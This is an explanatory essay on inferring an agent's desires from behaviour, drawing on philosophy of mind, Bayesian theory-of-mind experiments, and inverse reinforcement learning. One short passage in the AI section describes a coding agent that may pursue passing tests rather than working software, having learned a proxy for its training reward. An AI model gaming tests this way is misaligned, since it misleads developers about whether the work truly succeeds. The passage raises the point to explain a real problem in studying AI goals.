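# Inferring what an agent wants from what it does: desire as a theoretical term and the learning of goals from behaviour

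## Explaining an action by what the agent wants and believes

People routinely explain what others do by citing what they want and believe. An onlooker sees movements and hears words but cannot observe a desire directly, and so supposes that some desire explains the behaviour. Philosophers of mind ask what kind of supposition this is and what could justify it. Psychologists model how people arrive at it, economists estimate preferences from records of choices, and computer scientists write programs that compute an agent's goals from its behaviour. In all these fields, an agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal, a firm or possibly a machine. These fields all face the difficulty that the same behaviour usually fits several accounts of what the agent wanted.

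Suppose a student leaves his office at noon to get lunch. He walks past a Korean food truck that is close by and in full view, then around a large building to a Lebanese truck on the far side of campus, where he eats. An onlooker would probably conclude that he wanted Lebanese food more than Korean food and believed the Lebanese truck would be there and open. The onlooker saw only the student's behaviour and inferred the desire and the belief to explain it. Philosophers call words like "desire" and "belief" theoretical terms because they refer to unobserved things that explain what we observe.

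### How a desire and a belief explain the walk

A desire, or want, is a state that combines with beliefs to move an agent to act to bring something about. A belief is a state that represents how things are and guides the agent's pursuit of what it desires. They differ in whether the agent should revise them when they don't match the facts. If the Lebanese truck has not come to campus that day, the student ought to revise his mistaken belief that it is there, but he need not give up his unsatisfied desire for Lebanese food.

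According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held definition is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. If the definition left out belief, and a desire were only a disposition to act so as to bring something about, a woman with a tendency to stutter would count as wanting to stutter. Philosophers dispute whether even the definition that includes belief captures all there is to desire, but it is enough for the student's case. He would have had no reason to cross campus on a Tuesday if he had craved Lebanese food but believed that the truck came only on Fridays, or if he had known exactly where the truck stood but disliked the food.

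The same desire and belief also let the onlooker predict behaviour he has not yet seen. If a friend tells the student at the office door that the Lebanese truck has closed early, the student will probably stop at the Korean one. If the two trucks swap places tomorrow, he will take the short walk. If he is stuck in a meeting, he may ask someone to bring him a falafel. These predictions make the explanation more than a redescription of the walk. "He has a habit of going to the far side of campus" fits Tuesday's lunch equally well, but it predicts the long walk even after the trucks have swapped.

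Davidson (2001) gave the best-known philosophical statement of this pattern of explanation in *Essays on Actions and Events*, whose first essay dates from 1963. He held that whenever someone acts for a reason, they have a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. The attitude may be a lifelong trait, a moral conviction or a passing whim. He called the attitude and the belief together the "primary reason" for the action, and he argued that the primary reason causes the action.

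The causal claim matters to anyone who infers desires from behaviour. As Davidson pointed out, a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why he did it. Our student may well like Lebanese food and know where to find it, yet have crossed campus on Tuesday because he owed money to someone in the Korean queue. Both explanations make sense of the walk, but they cite different causes. So an onlooker who finds a desire and a belief that fit the walk still needs evidence that they caused it.

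The onlooker also cannot assume that the student wanted everything his walk brought about. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch to light a room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. The man's single action has several true descriptions, and his reason explains it under only some of them. Likewise, the student's walk got him lunch, wore down his shoes and made him late for a seminar.

People are practised at this kind of inference, and psychologists have measured how they do it. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) showed participants animations of an agent moving around a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Three trucks might come (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican), but at most two on any day. In one scenario, the agent passes the Korean truck, rounds a building, sees the Lebanese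 truck and goes back to the Korean one. The 16 participants judged that he liked Mexican food best and Lebanese least, and that he had set out believing the Mexican truck was probably in the far spot, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

The researchers compared these ratings with a computer model. The model assumes that an agent plans efficiently given its beliefs and desires, with a small penalty for each step. It then uses Bayes' rule to infer which combinations of belief and desire make the agent's path likely. Over 73 scenarios, the model's estimates of desire correlated with the average human rating at 0.91, and its estimates of belief at 0.78. For a simplified version, which assumed that the agent always knew where the trucks were, the correlations were 0.72 for desires and roughly zero for beliefs. A more recent model, in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*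 (2023), also identifies the absent Mexican truck as the favourite.

These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people, not how accurate either is. The agent was a triangle with no real preference about lunch, so neither the participants nor the model could be right or wrong about what it wanted. The researchers also left out five further scenarios in which the path made no sense for a rational agent. The results are good evidence that people explain movement by belief and desire in a graded and fairly systematic way, but the experiments were not designed to test how often such explanations are true of real students.

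### Two ways in which evidence can fall short

In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, an earlier paper from the same research programme, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) described the inference as "fundamentally ill-posed" because many combinations of belief and desire could explain the same behaviour. In their example, Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He may have wanted a book and believed the library was open. He may have been almost sure it was closed, but needed the book so badly that he went in case it was open. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box.

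Some of this uncertainty comes only from a lack of data. Seeing Harold's hands or a record of his earlier visits would help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives a textbook example, in which a shopper spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, but she may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, and looking in the bag would show how many of each she bought.

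In other cases, more data of the same kind cannot decide between two explanations. Suppose the two trucks always park in the same spots and the far side of campus is sunny. The student might walk there for the food, or he might not care which cuisine he eats and just like having lunch in the sun. Watching him for a year and recording 200 lunches would rule out that he prefers Korean food and dislikes walking, but every lunch would fit both the food and the sunshine explanations.

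Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that more than one theory fits the evidence, however much one collects. Some also use the word for a mere shortage of data, so they distinguish "transient" from "permanent" underdetermination. Statisticians call the problem non-identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would fix its value uniquely, and non-identifiable if two different values would give all possible data of that kind the same probabilities, so that no sample, however large, could favour one over the other. If the data narrow the possible values to a set but not to a single value, the quantity is partially identifiable, which is roughly the onlooker's position after 200 lunches.

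The phrase "of a given kind" matters because other observations can tell the two desires apart. If the trucks swap places for a single day, the lover of Lebanese food takes the short walk and the lover of sunshine takes the long one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers of science Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin made a similar point about scientific theories. What scientists can observe changes with their instruments and background assumptions, so later evidence may separate two theories that current evidence cannot. Other critics, among them Philip Kitcher, want to see an actual rival before they worry about underdetermination. Physics has a few convincing examples, such as Newton's theory combined with different assumptions about whether the universe is at rest or drifting at a constant speed. But most philosophers of science doubt that such rivals are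 common.

Kitcher's demand is easy to meet for desires. The student who likes the sun is a realistic example, and most people could easily think of several more. So underdetermination by narrow kinds of behavioural data is a common problem. It is much less obvious whether any rival explanations would fit all the behaviour that an agent could show in every situation.

### The student's walk as a decision problem

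Economics and computer science state the problem in a shared vocabulary, which makes it possible to say exactly what the data leave open. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the work of both fields. Both use the Markov decision process, which describes an agent making a series of choices whose results may depend partly on chance. "Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the agent got there. The student's lunch fits this framework.

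| Term | Meaning | The student's case |
|---|---|---|
| State, s | A situation the agent can be in | His position on the campus map, and whether he has eaten |
| Action, a | Something the agent can do in a state | A step north, south, east or west; staying put; eating |
| Transition probability, p(s′ given s, a) | The chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ | A step nearly always takes him where he meant to go, and otherwise leaves him where he was |
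| Reward function, r(s, a) | An assignment of numbers to states and actions that represents what the agent pursues | Minus 1 for each step; a positive number for eating, which is larger at a truck he likes better |
| Discount factor, γ | A number between 0 and 1 that multiplies reward once for each step it lies in the future | How much less a distant lunch counts than a near one |
| Policy, π | A rule that gives the probability of each action in each state | "At the Korean truck, walk on nine times out of ten" |

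The states, actions and transition probabilities together make up the environment. What the agent tries to make as large as possible is value: the sum of all the rewards it can expect from now on, each multiplied by the discount factor once for every step of delay. For a policy π and a starting state s,

V_π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ],

where r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. The best achievable value obeys a rule known as Bellman's equation,

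V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × the expected value of V at the next state ].

In words, the best that the agent can do from here is the best combination of an immediate reward and a discounted future.

In an invented example, the Korean truck is two steps from the office and the Lebanese truck is ten. Every step succeeds and has a reward of −1. A Korean lunch is worth 20 to the student and a Lebanese lunch 50, and the discount factor is 0.95. Stopping at the near truck has a value of −1 − 0.95 + 0.95² × 20, or about 16.1. Walking to the far truck yields 0.95¹⁰ × 50, or about 29.9, and the discounted steps subtract about 8.0, leaving about 21.9, so the student walks on. With a discount factor of 0.8, the near truck has a value of 11.0 and the far one 0.9, so he stops for Korean food because he is less patient, even though his preferences between the two cuisines are the same.

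The onlooker has to work backwards from the student's walk to the value he places on the lunch. Suppose she knows that he always takes the more valuable course of action, sets the value of a Korean lunch at 20 and assumes a discount factor of 0.95. The long walk then implies that a Lebanese lunch is worth more than about 40 to him, but not how much more, since he would take the same walk whether it was worth 41 or 400. If she assumes a discount factor of 0.8 instead, the threshold rises to about 144. The walk therefore gives her only a lower bound, which depends on how patient he is, and she has not observed that either.

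An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent knows which state it is in, but the student cannot see the far parking spot from his office. Baker and colleagues therefore used a partially observable version in both their 2011 and 2017 models. In this version, the agent assigns a probability to each possible arrangement of the trucks and updates it when a new part of campus comes into view. These probabilities represent the agent's beliefs, and the reward function represents its desires. A student who thought there was only a one-in-ten chance of finding the Lebanese truck would need a very strong taste for its food to set out.

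The other complication is that people are inconsistent. An agent that maximises value would take the same action every time it was in the same state, unless several actions tied for best, but real students sometimes choose differently. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually assume the agent sees something the analyst does not, such as a long queue or rain. The food-truck models instead assume that the agent chooses better actions more often than worse ones, with occasional lapses. Both are behavioural models, meaning assumptions about how a reward function gives rise to a policy, and observed actions are evidence about the reward function only given such a model.

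### Why the inference matters for AI

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a program starts from a reward function and searches by trial and error for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, starts from observed actions and computes a reward function that would account for them. It needs a behavioural model to do so, and its results are open to the same doubts as the onlooker's guess about lunch.

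The method is attractive because people find it hard to write down what they want. A win at chess is easy to score, but nobody has a formula for a well-cleaned table or a well-scrambled egg. A machine that could learn the reward function from demonstrations would not need one. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers used 110 million trips to estimate a model of travellers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, and reported that it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

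For a task like this, underdetermination may do little harm. If two reward functions recommend the same routes, the traveller need not care which one the software uses. It becomes a problem when circumstances change. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with little variation, so economists could not tell directly from past data how Danes would respond to a lower tax. They had to estimate what car owners want and then compute what they would do under different rates. Such a prediction is only as good as the estimate of preferences. Similarly, a campus planner who means to move the trucks needs to know whether the student came for the food or for the sun.

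The same problem arises when people try to find out what their machines pursue. Developers can watch an AI system in tests, but they also need to know how it will act in situations the tests did not cover, and that may depend on what it is pursuing, if anything. A coding agent that aims to write working software and one that aims to pass the code's tests will behave alike wherever those tests are thorough. Developers cannot infer the system's goal just from the reward they used in training, because the system could have learned to pursue something that merely correlated with that reward. Unlike with the student, it is also not obvious that a machine has any desires, and whether it does depends partly on what counts as a desire.

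## Desire as a theoretical term

The simplest way to settle what counts as a desire would be to find a behavioural test for it. For example, someone might count as wanting Lebanese food if he takes it whenever he can get it. In the first half of the twentieth century, several philosophers of science hoped to define psychological words this way. Carl Hempel argued in 1935 that "Paul has a toothache" is shorthand for a list of physical tests: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, he says that his tooth hurts when asked, a dentist finds decay, and so on. Hempel later gave up this view. Problems with such definitions are one reason many philosophers came to treat "desire" as a theoretical term.

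### Why one test is not enough

In *Testability and Meaning* (1936), Rudolf Carnap had difficulty defining "soluble", a much simpler word than "desire". Suppose we define "x is soluble in water" as "if anyone puts x in water, x dissolves". In the logic Carnap used, an if-sentence is true whenever its first half is false, so a wooden match that burnt up yesterday without ever touching water would count as soluble. Carnap proposed instead that if someone puts x in water, then x is soluble if and only if it dissolves. He called this a reduction sentence. It gives "soluble" a meaning only for things that someone has put in water, but other reduction sentences can add other tests.

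A word with several tests also carries the factual claim that those tests agree. The psychologists MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948) illustrated this with electric current. We can measure a current by the silver it deposits or by how far it deflects a needle. The two measurements agree, but no definition guarantees this. If they disagreed, physicists would have to revise their idea of what they were measuring.

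A reduction sentence for wanting might read: if a student stands midway between the two trucks, he wants Lebanese food more than Korean if and only if he goes to the Lebanese truck. This fails if he has mixed up the trucks or wants to avoid someone in the Korean queue. We can add that he must know which truck is which and have no other wish that interferes, but then the test includes a belief and another want, so it no longer defines wanting by behaviour alone.

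*Wants and Acts* (Francisco, 1974) examines philosophers' proposal that if someone wants to do a thing then, other things being equal, he will do it. Here "other things being equal" means that he wants nothing incompatible more, has the ability and the opportunity and knows it, has no scruples, has not forgotten, and is not too upset to act. A definition of wanting that includes all these conditions uses "want" to explain "want". It also fails for someone who wants two incompatible things equally, since he will leave at least one of them undone although there is nothing he wants more.

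### Hunger as a summary and hunger as a state

Psychologists who studied rats had a related disagreement about whether "drive" and "habit strength", terms in their equations, referred to anything inside the animal. MacCorquodale and Meehl proposed names for two ways of using such terms. An intervening variable is a quantity that the psychologist calculates from measured ones, without claiming that anything unobserved exists. A hypothetical construct is an entity or process that the psychologist claims exists but has not observed. The electrical resistance of a wire, which we can use to predict the current that a given voltage will produce, is like an intervening variable, and the electron is a hypothetical construct.

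In a simplified case, a rat presses a lever at a rate equal to H × D, where H grows with the number of presses that have earned it food, and D grows with the hours since it last ate its fill. A psychologist calls D the rat's hunger. If "hunger" is only a name for that part of the formula, the rat's hunger exists only to the extent that the formula fits, and it would make no sense to accept the formula and deny the hunger. Another psychologist could group the terms differently if that were more convenient. MacCorquodale and Meehl worked out that one of the behaviourist Clark Hull's equations, which had four measured variables, allowed 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables such as D.

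The psychologist may instead mean that going without food produces some condition in the rat's body or brain, and that this condition makes it press the lever. This claim could be false even if the formula fit perfectly, because hours without food might affect the pressing through several unrelated processes rather than a single condition. MacCorquodale and Meehl called the claim's extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. They compared it with the theory that a gas consists of small moving particles. One can derive from that theory the law that pressure times volume is constant at a given temperature, but one can't derive the existence of the particles from the law.

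Surplus meaning makes a claim riskier but also more useful. If a real condition lies behind the lever-pressing, it should also affect how fast the rat runs towards food and how much it eats, which the formula does not cover. But MacCorquodale and Meehl warned that theorists often add surplus meaning without noticing. Psychoanalysts introduced "libido" as a general term for sexual needs, and later explained symptoms by saying that libido flows, gets dammed up and returns to earlier channels. The nervous system has no such channels. MacCorquodale and Meehl argued that a hypothetical construct should at least be compatible with the findings of neighbouring sciences.

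The student's taste for Lebanese food can be read in both ways. It may be a summary of 200 lunches, in which case it cannot also explain them, because a summary of what he did did not cause him to do it. Or it may be a state he was already in when he left his office. Davidson's claim that a reason causes the action requires the second reading, as do most everyday explanations. On that reading, "desire" is a term for a hypothetical construct, and an onlooker who uses it is inferring a state she has not observed.

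Since no single observation defines such a state, researchers need another way to check that they are measuring it. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) named this task "construct validity" and held that it arises whenever no criterion is accepted as fully adequate to define the quality being measured. A researcher has to show that a proposed measure is related to many other things as the theory of the construct predicts.

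### The laws that surround wanting

For wanting, the philosophers Richard Brandt and Jaegwon Kim tried to write that theory down. Brandt and Kim (1963), in *Wants as Explanations of Actions*, connected wanting with feeling and attention as well as action. In paraphrase, if someone wants something to happen, then under normal conditions:

- if he did not expect it and suddenly learns that it will happen, he feels joy;
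- if he did expect it and suddenly learns that it will not happen, he feels disappointment;
- he finds it pleasant to daydream about it;
- if he thinks that some action would probably bring it about, and that it would probably not happen otherwise, he feels an impulse to act;
- he is more likely than he would otherwise be to notice things that could help to bring it about.

On this account, to explain the student's walk by a want is to place it in a pattern of regularities. The want that explains why he crossed campus also explains why he would be glad to hear of a second Lebanese truck and why he notices the smell of falafel before his friends do. Brandt and Kim wanted to show how far such explanations resemble those of natural science, which derive an event from laws and particular circumstances. They acknowledged that the resemblance is only approximate in places.

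Each regularity has exceptions. A tired man may feel no joy at good news, and a frightened one may find no pleasure in daydreams. Francisco concluded that none of these signs is necessary or sufficient for wanting. We can still rely on them because they usually occur together, which is a contingent fact about people. Electric current is similar, except that the silver and the needle agree almost perfectly, while joy, attention and action agree only roughly.

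It is also hard to say which of these statements are true by the meaning of "want" and which are discoveries. William Alston, whose view Francisco discusses, thought most fall in between. It is true by definition that a person who wants something is not indifferent to getting it, while it is a finding of psychology that people whose wants are frustrated tend to become aggressive. But if someone's thoughts never returned to a thing, and he never noticed it when it was in front of him, we would begin to doubt that he wanted it, though we couldn't say exactly which missing sign had settled the matter.

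### Defining desire by its role

In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, David Lewis (1972) adapted a technique from Frank Ramsey to turn such a loose collection of statements into a definition. He introduced it with a story in which a detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body. Among other things, Y set a time bomb in the attic and X met Z in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names before, but they come to understand them from the story, because "X" means whoever did what X does in the story. If they then learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard respectively, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum.

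Lewis proposed treating the names of mental states in the same way. The story consists of platitudes, by which he meant things that everybody knows about how mental states cause one another and cause behaviour, and that everybody knows everybody else knows. A real version would contain many, but three are enough to show the method.

1. Going without food for several hours tends to cause a person to desire food.
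2. If a person desires food and believes that some action would get it, the desire and the belief together tend to cause the action.
3. If a person desires food and comes to believe that there is none to be had, the desire and the belief together tend to make the person's face fall.

Join the three with "and", and write the result as T[desire, belief]. The brackets hold the two terms that the theory is supposed to define. We already understand the rest of the vocabulary, including "food", "face", "action" and "cause". The next step is to replace the two mental terms by variables throughout:

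1. Going without food for several hours tends to put a person in state x towards food.
2. If a person is in state x towards food, and in state y towards the proposition that some action would get it, x and y together tend to cause the action.
3. If a person is in state x towards food, and in state y towards the proposition that there is none to be had, x and y together tend to make the person's face fall.

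This is T[x, y], which contains no mental words. Putting "there are" in front of it gives what philosophers call the Ramsey sentence:

∃x ∃y T[x, y].

On this theory, there are two states, x and y, related to each other, to food deprivation and to behaviour as the platitudes describe. Lewis added that there must be only one such pair. Desire is then defined as the first member of that pair and belief as the second. A state's causal role is the pattern of causes and effects that the theory assigns to it, and whatever state has those causes and effects occupies the role.

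The method removes the circle that Francisco found. A definition of desire had to mention belief and other desires, and a definition of belief would have had to mention desire. Lewis defines them all at once, just as the detective explains who X is partly by what X did with Z, and who Z is partly by what X gave him. The variables preserve these connections, and the finished definition uses only words we already understood.

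Some platitudes may turn out to be false, so Lewis built the theory as a cluster, which is true if most of the platitudes are. With our three, the theory would be that 1 and 2 hold, or 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. If psychologists found that disappointment never shows in people's faces, people would still have desires. A definition that rested on a single behavioural test would fail if that test did.

Whether every platitude should be this dispensable is open to dispute. If a desire is only a disposition to act on one's beliefs, then Nora desires tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her good feelings about tea are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, merely associated effects. Finlay likewise argues in *Motivation to the Means* that wanting an end partly consists in being motivated towards what one believes to be the means. On that view the second platitude is compulsory.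 On a simple cluster view, a being that felt pleased and disappointed at the right times but never acted might still count as having desires.

The definition does not guarantee that any state fits it. If exactly one state occupies the role of desire in human beings, then that state is desire, and neuroscientists who found it would be like the guests who learn about Plum. If no state comes close to occupying the role, nobody has ever desired anything, a possibility some philosophers take seriously. The definition can contain a small error and still pick out a state. If the detective had said Y was in the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, "Y" would still name the person who fits the rest of the story.

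Lewis also thought that if several states fit, "desire" would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two. A theory as thin as our three platitudes immediately has this problem. Hours without food set off a chain of events in the body and brain, and an early and a late link might both satisfy all three platitudes. More platitudes would rule out some candidates, but it is hard to know in advance that only one would remain. Lewis allowed that different states might fill the role in different species, or even in different people.

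### The story of Jones

Lewis took the idea that ordinary people might have such a theory from the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagined ancestors who could talk about public objects and about what people say and do, but had no words for inner states. They could describe what a person was likely to do, but could not explain why people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. One of them, Jones, suggested that inner episodes cause this behaviour. He modelled these episodes on speech and called them thoughts. His neighbours learned to use the theory to explain one another's behaviour, and later to apply it to themselves. With practice, each could report his own thoughts without first looking at his own behaviour.

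Sellars told the story about thoughts and sense impressions, and Lewis extended it to mental states in general. Lewis acknowledged that no such theorist ever lived. He said the story is a "good myth" if our words for mental states mean what they would have meant had it been true. He said he had not tested this, but he offered one piece of evidence. Many philosophers have found it plausible that statements linking mental states with behaviour are true by definition, as we would expect if such statements had given the words their meaning. This is rather slight support, because the link might seem plausible for other reasons, such as the way parents teach children the words.

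### Knowing one's own desires

An obvious objection is that people do not seem to theorise about their own desires. The student does not watch himself cross campus and conclude that he must want falafel. Alvin Goldman argued that if a want were only a disposition to behave in certain ways, we would have to infer our own wants from our behaviour, as other people do, and we plainly don't. Francisco agreed with him.

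Sellars's answer, in the last part of the Jones story, is that a term can enter the language through a theory and later be used in direct reports. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before anyone had recognised it through a telescope, and it was the same planet afterwards. If a desire is an inner state, it can cause a person to believe that he has it without his having to infer it from his behaviour. Goldman's objection is therefore a good one against defining desires as behavioural dispositions, but it does not refute the theoretical-term account. Lewis also showed that his method is compatible even with infallible introspection. One would only have to add the platitude that nobody believes he is in pain unless he is, and require that the states named by the theory satisfy it.

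There is also evidence that introspection is less direct than it feels. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same theories they would use to explain anyone else's.

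The shoppers were wrong about what had caused their choice, but the experiment gives no reason to doubt that they knew they wanted good stockings. An onlooker can therefore often find out what the student wants by asking him. His account of why he took a particular walk is less reliable, and whatever he says is also behaviour that needs explaining.

### Whether a desire can cause what it is a desire for

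In the 1950s and 1960s many philosophers thought that desires could not be causes. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, sets out their argument. A person's reasons have some conceptual connection to her actions, but a cause and its effect must be logically independent, a principle that goes back to David Hume. So reasons do not cause actions. A. I. Melden, the best-known defender of this argument, held that a cause must be describable without mentioning anything else, and that no one can describe a desire without saying what it is a desire for. The argument seems to threaten Lewis's method in particular, which defines desire by what it tends to cause.

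Davidson answered the logical connection argument in 1963. Events cause one another however we describe them, while logical connections hold between descriptions. If a short circuit caused a fire, we can also call the short circuit "the cause of the fire". The sentence "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is true by logic, but the short circuit still caused the fire.

Francisco added that Melden had confused the idea of a desired thing with actually getting it. The student's desire for a Lebanese lunch is logically connected with the idea of a Lebanese lunch, because otherwise it would be a different desire. It has no logical connection with the lunch he later eats or the steps he takes to get it, since he can have the desire without ever leaving his desk. This criticism defeats Melden's argument but doesn't show that wants cause actions, which Francisco himself doubted. Davidson argued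 that they do because someone can have one reason for an action but do it for another, and only causation seems to distinguish the reason they acted on from the one they merely had.

### Imagining instead of theorising

A different criticism concerns how people work out what others want. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, both in 1986, and Goldman in 1989 argued that people do not need a theory of mind to do this, because they can use their own minds as models. To predict what the student will do when his truck is closed, the onlooker imagines wanting falafel and finding the truck shut, decides what she would do without acting on it, and expects him to do the same. Heal argued that a theory could hardly do as well, because almost anything can bear on a person's decision and nobody could write down in advance which considerations another person will find relevant.

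Simulation, as philosophers call this, probably plays some part in how people understand each other, but it does less to change what they claim when they attribute a desire. After imagining herself in the student's place, the onlooker still concludes that he is in a certain state and that this state led him across campus. Lewis's definition concerns what she means by that conclusion, while simulation theorists describe how she reached it. If they are right, she need not have the platitudes stored in her head, and the Jones story becomes less plausible as a guide to how people actually think.

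Simulation does not narrow down an agent's desires any further than a theory does. To infer a desire from the walk, the onlooker has to try out pretended desires and beliefs until some combination leads her to take the same walk. If a love of sunshine and a love of Lebanese food both do so, she has to choose between them, as she would with a theory. The computer model of Baker and colleagues works in much the same way, trying combinations of belief and desire in a planning program, and it could be described as either a theory or a simulation.

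### Desires that explain nothing

Perhaps the most serious objection is that attributing desires is too easy, because we can find a desire that fits whatever someone does. If a man gives up his seat on the bus, we say he wanted to help. If he groans as he does it, we say he wanted to do his duty, and if he keeps the seat, we say he wanted to sit.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that a matching desire accompanies every intentional action but denied that the desire always explains the action. Some desires, such as hunger, come over us. We arrive at others, which he called motivated, by deciding that there is a reason to do something. When a person acts on such a reason, the reason explains his action. It follows from his acting on it that he wants to do what he does, but only in the sense that anyone who pursues a goal on purpose wants to reach it.

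Piper (2008), in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, distinguishes two conceptions of desire that defenders of belief-desire explanation tend to conflate. On the "orthodox" view, desires are real events with causal power, which makes it doubtful that a desire precedes every action. On the "revisionist" view, a desire is a theoretical construct that we use to redescribe an action afterwards, by crediting the agent with wanting whatever the behaviour seems designed to achieve. Every action then has its desire, but Piper argues that the more widely we attribute desires in this way, the less they explain. Her "theoretical construct" is close to what MacCorquodale and Meehl called an intervening variable, and very unlike their hypothetical construct.

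Piper also cites fieldwork by Kit Roberts among the Tabwa, who live around the south-western shore of Lake Tanganyika. When asked what someone wants, they typically describe at length what normally happens in such circumstances, and they do not understand when the questioner insists. Piper takes this as a sign that desires, as identifiable events, may be a product of the way certain societies talk. But her evidence is brief and second-hand, and it bears more on whether the Tabwa have the concept of desire than on whether they have desires. People could have desires without the concept, just as they had bacteria before they had a word for them. Roberts's fieldwork is more of a problem for Lewis's assumption that everybody knows the platitudes.

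Some philosophers maintain despite such doubts that every action requires a desire. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, defends the claim that an action needs a desire and a suitable belief about means, and no other mental state. Whether this claim is empty depends on what else a desire does. If the only evidence for a desire is the action it is supposed to explain, the critics are right. But attributing a desire as Brandt and Kim do has further consequences and can turn out to be mistaken. Piper says that their account belongs with the orthodox view, whatever they intended.

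Suppose that the student crossed campus because he had promised to try the Lebanese truck with a friend. An onlooker who saw only the walk would say that he wanted Lebanese food. But he did not think about the food beforehand, did not notice a poster for it on the way, and was relieved to find the truck closed. His relief counts against his having wanted a Lebanese lunch, even if he walked there purposefully. It is still reasonable to explain the walk by his desire to keep his promise, and that explanation can also be tested, for instance by whether he would have gone if the friend had cancelled.

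## What kind of state a desire is

Philosophers disagree about whether desire has anything to do with feeling. Unless it does, the student's relief at the closed truck doesn't count against his having wanted a Lebanese lunch. Some hold that a desire is just a disposition to act. Others count pleasure, disappointment and daydreams as part of what makes a state a desire. A few think neuroscientists will have to discover what desires are, as chemists discovered what water is.

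The choice between these views affects how much an onlooker could ever learn about the student's desires by watching him. If desires are dispositions to act, an onlooker who knew everything he has done and would do in any situation would know nearly everything about what he wants. On the other views, two people could act alike in every actual and possible situation and still want different things.

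### Desire as a disposition to act

The usual form of the dispositional theory comes from Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984). A person desires that P if she is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about if her beliefs were true. This allows for mistakes. A student who walks to a spot that the Lebanese truck has left gets no lunch, but he would if he were right about where it parks. In *Defending the motivational theory of desire*, Pineda-Oliva (2021) supposes only that the person's beliefs, perceptions and memories relevant to finding or getting the desired thing are correct.

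Something can have a disposition without showing it. A glass on a shelf is fragile even when nothing is breaking it. Similarly, a student may want falafel while he is asleep, or while he stays at his desk because he has a stronger desire to finish an essay. Someone who wants the weather to turn cooler can do nothing about it, but Pineda-Oliva says this person still has the disposition, because they would try if they came to believe they could succeed.

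Habits and intentions also dispose people to act, so Pineda-Oliva has to distinguish them from desires. Only one kind of event, answering the phone, triggers his habit of pacing up and down, and the habit always takes the same form, whereas his desire to visit Canada could lead him to do many different things. An intention monitors an action and corrects it as it unfolds. This is why he thinks nobody can hold two incompatible intentions at once, whereas people often hold incompatible desires.

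Pineda-Oliva's main argument for the theory is that people usually stop wanting something once they believe they have it. After he has spoken to his boss about a pay rise, he is no longer disposed to bring that conversation about, so the desire ends. Some philosophers hold instead that to desire something is for it to appear good. Their theory doesn't explain why the desire ends, because the conversation may seem just as good afterwards.

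The definition may include states that are not desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Dennis Stampe, in which a tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him nervous, and his nerves dispose him to serve that way. He fits the definition, but he does not want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by saying that a desire must have the function of producing the action, as a heart has the function of pumping blood. The player's belief causes the fault, but that is not its function. This version makes the theory less simple, because a state's function may depend on how it evolved, which a record of behaviour does not show.

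### The man who turns on radios

Warren Quinn raised a different kind of objection to the theory in 1993. He imagined being in a state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off. He doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else, and the state consists only of this disposition. Quinn thought such a state might explain why he turns on a particular radio but would give him no reason to do it.

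Unlike a reflex such as a sneeze, the man's behaviour depends on his beliefs. Smithies and Weiss, in *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, assume that he will enter a room because he believes there are radios in it, and will stay out if he believes that someone has wired them to explosives. He therefore fits Stalnaker's definition of desire. But they argue that he has no desire to turn on radios, because desires give people reasons to act and he can find no reason to turn them on, however long he reflects. In their view, he lacks any disposition to feel attracted to doing so.

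Pineda-Oliva replies that the man does want to turn on radios, and that the case seems odd only because he has no further purpose. People do some things purely for their own sake, such as watching a bird fly across the sky. If the man were instead disposed to be in noisy places, and so opened windows, sang and turned on radios, we would readily say that he wanted noise. He might say that he detests turning on radios, but Pineda-Oliva compares him in that case to an addict who detests the drug she is taking, yet wants it and also wants not to want it.

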